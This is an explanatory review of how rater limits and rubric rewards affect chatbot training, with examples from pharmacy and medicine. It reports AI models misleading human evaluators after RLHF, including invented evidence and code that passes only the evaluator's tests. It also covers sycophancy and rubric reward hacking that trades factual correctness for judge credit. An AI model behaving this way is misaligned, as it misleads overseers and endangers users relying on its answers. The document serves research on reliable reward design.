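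Each question has four options, so guessing every time would score about 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. A guideline telling the non-experts to consult a reliable source would hardly have helped, because they could already do so. They presumably didn't know what to search for, or couldn't tell whether a page answered the question.

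Rating an answer differs from answering a question because the rater sees the chatbot's reasoning, which may make an error easier to find or may persuade the rater to accept it.

AI models have since overtaken both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a best score of 95.45% on a harder subset of the test in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. At that level, even an expert's objection is weak evidence that the model is wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, an expert answering the same questions separately is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 38% of the questions. The expert will be right in fewer than one in ten of those disagreements. The company would learn more by having the expert examine the model's evidence than by comparing the two answers.

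### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

Lay raters do much better on news stories. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected, for example because they were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's name.

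The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating from a balanced group of eight Democrats and Republicans, all laypeople who saw the publisher, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 22 laypeople the correlation rose to 0.66.

This comparison slightly favors the crowd. The 0.62 is the correlation between individual fact-checkers, whereas the crowd's ratings are compared with the average of three fact-checkers, and averaging cancels out some individual quirks. If a fourth fact-checker had agreed with the other three as much as they agreed among themselves, the fourth's ratings would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the three (0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3)). By this standard, 22 laypeople did almost as well as one professional.

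Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They measured how often a crowd's most common verdict matched that of professional fact-checkers. Crowds of randomly chosen people stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Combining the crowd's answers with machine learning helped in only two of the versions they tried. Those two reached 68% on a set of articles where professionals reached 69.4%.

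In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), Godel's team set out three differences that might explain the contrast.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | From mainstream and low-quality publishers | Popular articles from low-quality publishers only |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What laypeople read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |

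The first two differences affect how much a layperson can work out without training. An unfamiliar publisher is a useful warning sign when some of the other articles come from well-known newspapers, but not when every article comes from a dubious site. Whether an old story was true has often been publicly established, so a rater may remember the answer. For a story published yesterday, someone has to find evidence and decide how far to trust it, which fact-checkers are trained to do.

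Even in Allen and colleagues' study, the crowd did worse on harder articles. When all three fact-checkers had given an article the same verdict, a large crowd rated a true article above an untrue one at least 90% of the time. When the fact-checkers had disagreed, it did so 74% to 78% of the time. Some of that drop may be due to the fact-checkers' mistakes rather than the crowd's.

Voting can also recover knowledge that most voters lack, but only if the right answer gets more votes than any wrong one. The non-experts on GPQA knew about 12% of the answers. If a different 12% of people knew each answer and everyone else guessed evenly among the four options, the right option would get 34% of the votes and each wrong one 22%, so a large enough crowd would nearly always be right. If they all knew the same 12% of the answers, voting would add almost nothing.

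Researchers summarise the evidence on crowds differently. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, conclude that community efforts are valuable but cannot replace professional fact-checkers.

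### Expert, crowd and model labels

Untrained raters can do badly even when a task requires no specialist knowledge. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied whether people and language models could tell if one text was factually consistent with another. Several models relabelled 640 examples from four existing collections. Three untrained workers from the website Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of 400 examples. Two of the researchers, who knew the task and its guidelines well, acted as experts and labelled 222 examples on which the models' labels conflicted with the original ones.

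The table gives Fleiss' kappa for agreement within each group. The disputed examples were harder than the rest, so the second column is the fairer comparison.

| Who labelled | All examples labelled | Disputed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Two experts before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, with four wordings of the instructions | 0.71 | 0.57 |
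| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The crowd workers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, and they were too lenient. Their majority vote was "consistent" for about 76% of the examples, compared with roughly 37% in the original labels. If the original labels were right, the crowd missed at least six in ten of the inconsistencies.

GPT-4's kappa of 0.71 measures only how consistently the model gave the same label when the researchers reworded the instructions, so it doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. On the disputed examples, the four models agreed with each other less than the two experts did before discussing them.

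Nahum and colleagues also found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels in each collection were wrong. After they corrected those labels, the models' F1 score against the labels rose from 0.72 to 0.83. The correction favours the models somewhat, because the researchers kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so a mistake shared by a model and an earlier annotator would have gone unnoticed.

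The two experts also missed inconsistencies, but less often than the crowd did, and they could correct each other. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had seen a problem that the other hadn't.

These results come from the cheapest kind of crowd workers. Workers who completed more examples were more accurate, and AI companies usually train and test their raters, so we should expect professional raters to have a kappa above 0.07. The results show that part of what is lost without experts is practice at careful checking, which a company can teach its raters without training them as pharmacists.

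Untrained raters may also apply a different standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from astronomy abstracts. Their agreement (kappa) was only about 0.2, while two leading language models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. The instructions didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved", and the paper attributes some of the disagreement to this. It recommends using fewer labels and writing the criteria as conditions a rater can check.

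One non-expert is too few to show how common this is. But how sceptical to be is the sort of standard Collins thinks people learn from colleagues in their field. A guideline could supply part of it, for example by telling raters to call a question resolved only if two independent teams have reported the same result.

### When confidence passes for accuracy

A rater who can't check a claim still has to label it, and may rely on how the answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing several language models to be cautious and uncertain in some answers and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowd workers who didn't know about these instructions marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

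| Tone of the answers | Marked factually wrong by the crowd | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowd thought those answers contained the fewest. The cautious answers were probably more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased, but the gap between their error counts and the crowd's for the assertive answers is too large for a modest bias to explain.

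The crowd workers had clear written instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to follow them. The researchers paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time a worker also had to look for contradictions, repetition, irrelevant material and other faults.

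Raters also let their general opinion of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. To test this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant, but that doesn't make its facts wrong. The workers rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them.

When another group of workers gave each answer a single score for quality, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. In the experiment on tone, answers that people found more assertive also tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. But a developer who trains a model on the scores will reward assertiveness either way.

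### What training does with these labels

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. For example, if raters who can't check the facts choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct answer to the same question 60% of the time, a reward model like InstructGPT's would score the confident answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher.

If training on this reward fully succeeds, the language model gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

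p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the model initially gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the confident but wrong answer become about 58 to 1. The model would give that answer 98% of the time, even though raters chose the other one 40% of the time. In practice, training usually stops before this point, but it still pushes the model towards the confident answer.

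By the same calculation, if raters can check the answers and choose the correct one 60% of the time, training makes the model almost certain to give that answer. A developer can therefore use imperfect raters, as long as most of their choices are correct on each kind of question. On questions they can't check, raters judge answers by how convincing they are, so training makes the model more convincing.

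Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when a bias in preference data changes the trained model's behaviour. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an analysis of data collected by Anthropic found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. It also says that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

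*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to find. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and could write their own tests for it. The researchers compared how often people accepted the model's wrong answers before and after this training.

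| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators' approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 points. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the tests the evaluator had written.

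Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Because the language model could seldom find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have identified it, sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn a reward.

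Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. This time they used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

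*Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long text. They add that many companies also have to shorten their training texts.

Given the critique, the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. But a reward model that scores arguments without access to the story is in much the same position as a lay rater judging an answer about kidney dosing. The comparison is weaker for the language model, because the one in the experiment also lacked the story, while a modern chatbot can often give the right dose. If the chatbot's correct answers are also its most convincing ones, training on lay ratings may do little harm. The risk is greatest on questions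 where the chatbot can't give the right answer and the rater can't tell that its answer is wrong.

### Getting specialists' knowledge into the labels

Specialists working alone also miss many errors, so sending them the difficult items doesn't fully solve the problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level researchers check claims in long AI-written reports on their own fields. Each researcher proposed six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Four in five of these contained an error that Huang and colleagues had inserted, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

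The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Only a fifth of the test claims were accurate, so mistaking accurate claims for errors can explain at most about half of the mistakes. The specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the claims with inserted errors.

The specialists did much better when they had somebody else's evidence to examine. In later rounds, an AI system searched for literature on each claim and gave its own verdict. If the verdict differed from the current label, the specialist compared the evidence for each and decided which was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

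Some of that improvement may have come from a second look at the claims, because the published comparison has no group that spent the same extra time without AI. The specialists could also have improved their scores just by deferring to better systems. And if a specialist and the AI make the same mistake, there is no dispute to review. Reviewing disputes is still a promising way to use scarce experts, especially since Huang and colleagues found it impractical to have several specialists check every claim. Few people have the narrow expertise needed to check any one of these reports.

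Lay raters might benefit less than experts from AI-written critiques. A pharmacist can recognise that a critique is right when it says verapamil interacts with Paxlovid, but a lay rater may only be able to judge whether the critique or the original answer sounds more convincing. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and others whose title states its conclusion, that language models help people verify truthfulness "except when they are convincingly wrong". Wen and colleagues write that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

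A critique is more useful to a lay rater if it points to something she can check herself. If it quotes the line about verapamil in Paxlovid's official product information, she can compare that line with the answer without having to think of the interaction or find the right page. Her task is then closer to Rashkin and colleagues' test of whether a source supports a statement. She still depends on the AI to choose a relevant and current source.

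A company that can't afford a specialist for every item can let raters abstain, as Philipp and colleagues did with their physicians, and send a specialist only the items they abstain on. But raters abstain only when they notice that they are unsure. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators were more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF, so the most misleading answers would not have reached a specialist.

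Pay can also discourage abstaining. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for answering "unsure". An evaluator with a 50% chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. The researchers chose these payments deliberately to get definite answers. A company that wants raters to pass difficult items to a specialist should pay at least as much for "unsure" as a guess would earn on average.

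Models can find some of the mistakes that raters don't notice. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the experts found 84 wrong labels by reviewing the 222 disputed examples instead of all 640. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. The researchers also changed or removed suspicious labels in training data without expert review, which improved the models they trained by up to 4%. But a company that corrects labels this way risks teaching its next model the mistakes of the current ones.

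Neither abstentions nor model flags reveal errors that both the rater and the model overlooked. To estimate how common those are, specialists need to review a random sample of the answers that both passed. If pharmacists check 300 such answers and find no dangerous errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). This assumes that the pharmacists find every error. If they find only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The sample is also too small to rule out rare errors, because if one answer in a thousand were dangerous, 300 answers would still have a 74% chance of containing none.

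The company would learn more by sampling each subject separately. Lay raters may be reliable on museum opening times but miss most errors about drug interactions, and an overall error rate would hide the difference. Once the company knows which subjects its raters get wrong, it can send answers on those subjects to a specialist without relying on the raters to recognise what they don't know.

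## Using written criteria as the training reward

A company with too few pharmacists to rate every answer can ask them to write a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria, often for a single prompt. The rubric replaces the rankings of whole answers used to train InstructGPT. A language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward.

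### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

R = ( Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ) / Σ |w|

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ is the sum over criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ is the sum over those with negative weights, and Σ is the sum over all of them, so R lies between 0 and 1.

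Suppose a 55-year-old asks whether to start taking aspirin, and a pharmacist writes four criteria for the answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer with a falsehood | Shorter, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the choice depends on the person's own risks | 5 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists conditions that raise this risk, such as ulcers | 3 | Met | Not met |
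| Recommends a full-strength tablet every day | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 15/15 = 1.0 | 12/15 = 0.8 |

The long answer also includes the false claim that coated aspirin tablets can't cause bleeding, which could persuade a reader with an ulcer that aspirin is safe for them. No criterion covers coated tablets, so the answer keeps its perfect score. The shorter answer contains no errors but loses 0.2 for leaving out the list of conditions.

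Training then favours the long answer. With GRPO, the algorithm that most rubric studies use, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, to the same prompt. The algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### The case for rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubrics with a simpler reward, an overall mark from 1 to 10 that the judge gives each answer without a rubric. Language models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the rubrics were used to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark. Training this way led to scores up to 31% higher than training with the simpler reward on HealthBench, the test built from physicians'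 criteria, and 7% higher on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. Adding up the criteria's weights also worked, but less well.

A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response contains correct information, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

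Rubrics were also better when the model writing them could see a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on those rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers and 34.8% for criteria written by people. This could ease the long-standing difficulty of getting experts to state their rules. A pharmacist who can't list everything she checks may still be able to write a good answer, and a model can turn that answer into criteria.

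The HealthBench gains need some caution because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and marked the main HealthBench results. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well on both, even if its answers were no better. The GPQA gain is smaller but more reliable, since those questions have an answer key.

Under one of the published rubrics, an answer can also recommend the wrong dose and lose few points. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric requires the answer to calculate the full correction (780 milliequivalents), explain why doctors give only part of it at first, and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used to add up the criteria, an answer that recommended the wrong amount but met the other six criteria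 would score 0.81.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

The reward is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. To measure how much the judge matters, Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of one model on medical and science questions, changing only the judge. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

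Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so the model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed the same rise.

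The mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as mentioning ulcers when the criterion required ulcers and liver disease. They treated implied points as stated, an issue that also caused disagreement among the physicians in *ClinConsensus*. They also accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

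### A better rubric score and a worse answer

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

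| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the scale for factual correctness, 5 meant one or two minor errors and 3 meant three or four incorrect claims. Training therefore moved the average answer about halfway from the first description to the second. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model's measured score rises while the model gets worse at what the score is supposed to measure.

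The answers also became nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims because they made more claims overall, but the share that was false was no higher. A score based on the share of atomic claims that are correct might therefore have missed the decline.

### Why content is easier to list than errors

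Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. Criteria about what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria about what to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on those about what to avoid.

A rubric writer would find it hard to achieve a better balance. A pharmacist can list what an answer about aspirin should contain because a good answer has only a few essential parts, but she can't list every possible error. An answer can give any of countless wrong doses, invent a study, confuse two drugs or exaggerate a benefit. She can list the errors she has seen, but the model may make new ones as training changes its answers.

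Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes in their rubrics, but removing these criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because the writer has to predict how the model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every error, but it doesn't identify which statements are false. To identify them, the judge needs the pharmacist's knowledge, which the rubric was supposed to supply.

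Such a criterion also needs a large weight if the judge often misses errors. Suppose the pharmacist adds it to the aspirin rubric with a weight of 3. If the judge detects the false claim about coated tablets, the two answers tie at 15/18. If it detects such claims only a fifth of the time, about the rate for first-pass raters in Cecil and Freedman's study, the long answer loses a fifth of the weight on average. The new criterion would then need a weight above 15, the combined weight of the other four, to outweigh the long answer's three-point lead. And since an answer fails the criterion after one falsehood, a second does not lower the score further.

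### How strong the evidence is

All the verdicts in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison came from language models, which may share blind spots. The panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but the researchers tested this only on individual criteria, not on the overall comparison without a rubric. For that comparison, they told the panel to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

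They also ran each training setting only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. Their evidence that the balance of criteria caused the decline is correlational. On HealthBench, where criteria about what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight, factual correctness fell by only 0.42. That fits their explanation, but physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and language models wrote the others, so the two sets differ in more than their balance.

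*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the experiment with different models and three training runs per setting. The trained model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

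The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easier points. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as it changed when they merely reworded an answer.

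They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. With the wording unchanged, this raised the score for appropriate decisions from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding a "failure clause" to each, such as losing its points for delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. Making the answers 42% shorter without changing how points were added barely helped (27.1). This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. But the score stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up points explains only part of the decline.

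Grouping also doesn't catch a falsehood that nobody listed. If the pharmacist grouped the two aspirin criteria about bleeding, the long answer would still score 1.0, while the shorter one would lose the points for both and fall to 0.53. A failure clause could catch the claim about coated tablets only if its wording covered that kind of error.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with an estimate of quality based on the whole pattern of verdicts. The estimate accounts for how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad. This increased the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points, but the estimate, too, uses only the listed criteria.

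### Revising the rubric and adding penalties

If nobody can predict a model's mistakes, a company can add criteria as the mistakes appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this throughout training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns the important differences into new criteria, much as people revise their criteria while grading. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

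Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They then prove that

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] · ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the gradient that the true reward would give in one training step, and g_R is the gradient from the rubric. The square root measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the limit on how far the rubric's gradient can be from the true reward's. But if the possible errors are endless, the missing criteria may always carry a lot of weight.

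The comparisons also miss errors that both answers share. Rezaei and colleagues tell the language model to base new criteria on differences between the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If both answers claim that coated aspirin can't cause bleeding, the model won't write a criterion against that claim.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and a company could combine this repair with changes made during training.

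In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several fixes on the same medical questions. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model with the original and rated factual correctness from 1 to 7, without using the rubrics.

| Reward | Preferred to the original model | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | – | 4.90 |
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 3.77 |
| General criteria against errors and padding added | 4.3% | 3.76 |
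| Heavier weights on criteria about what to avoid | 8.5% | Not reported |
| Criteria revised during training | 10.6% | 4.05 |
| Every sentence checked (FORK) | 68.0% | 4.81 |

Adding a criterion that "every claim is correct and supported" made no difference to factual correctness. The answers in this experiment were very long, and the criterion can't distinguish between them if they all contain at least one error. For example, the model trained on the standard rubric answered a question about coughing, ended with "Stay well!", and then began answering it again.

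FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, checks everything the answer contains. A language model splits the answer into sentences and decides whether each is both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The share that passes is the answer's precision, P. The ordinary rubric score is its recall, R, and in its simplest form the reward is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A low value for either lowers F, so the model can't make up for many false or useless sentences by covering more of the rubric. The trained model's answers were less than half as long as those from the standard rubric but met nearly as many criteria.

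The method prevented most of the damage, but factual correctness still ended slightly below where it started. Like a score based on atomic claims, the method gives a dangerous error the same weight as a trivial one. If the long aspirin answer has ten sentences and only the one about coated tablets fails, its precision is 0.9 and its reward is 0.95. The shorter answer has perfect precision but a rubric score of 0.8, so its reward is only 0.89, and the long answer still ranks higher. The judge also has to recognise the error, and the factual correctness scores from Ryu and colleagues' training judge had a correlation of only 0.70 with those from a panel of stronger models.

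### Checking the facts directly

A judge that can look things up depends less on its prior knowledge. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) replaced the rubric with a system that extracts each claim from an answer and checks it against web search results. They cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made the method fast enough for training.

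Rewarding accuracy alone taught the model to write short answers with fewer facts. When they also rewarded detail, the model could raise its score by changing the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They settled on a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and overall quality. Across six tests, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts.

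This accuracy result is much better than any of the rubric repairs achieved, although the tests and models differ. But this formula counts every claim equally too, so a long answer with one serious error can still score higher than a shorter, correct one.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter rule. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and documents retrieved for the question, and 0 otherwise. The long answer would earn 0 if a document contradicted it on the bleeding risk of coated tablets, however much else it got right. But the checker looks only for contradictions, so a false claim passes if none of the documents discusses it. The rule also gives no credit for completeness, and training relies on a penalty for drifting from the original model to preserve the correct answers that model already gives.

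### Requiring evidence for each criterion

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) kept the rubric but made its points harder to earn. They identified what they call vacuous credit, in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer contains nothing that meets it. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it the points.

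To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted general statements unrelated to the criterion, the judges kept their verdicts 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, so deleting the relevant content did affect the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

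In their correction, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. Another score, for how well evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, caps the total reward, so an error that nobody listed can still lower it. If the claim about coated tablets lowered the long answer's support score to 0.7, its reward could be at most 0.7, below the shorter answer's 0.8.

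Fan and Yoon also reworded vague criteria during training, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and gave more weight to criteria the model often failed. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with standard GRPO. They ran each setting only once, and some of the gain may not require better rubrics. On the hardest HealthBench questions, their method scored 13.02 with one model, but a variant of the training algorithm without their changes scored 13.28.

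The finished rubric was also much less useful on its own. When Fan and Yoon trained the same model from the beginning with the final wording and weights, it scored 9.04 on those questions, below the 10.56 it reached with standard GRPO. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revised criteria worked because they matched the mistakes the model was making at the time. If so, a company can't assume that a rubric it refined for one model will work for the next one.
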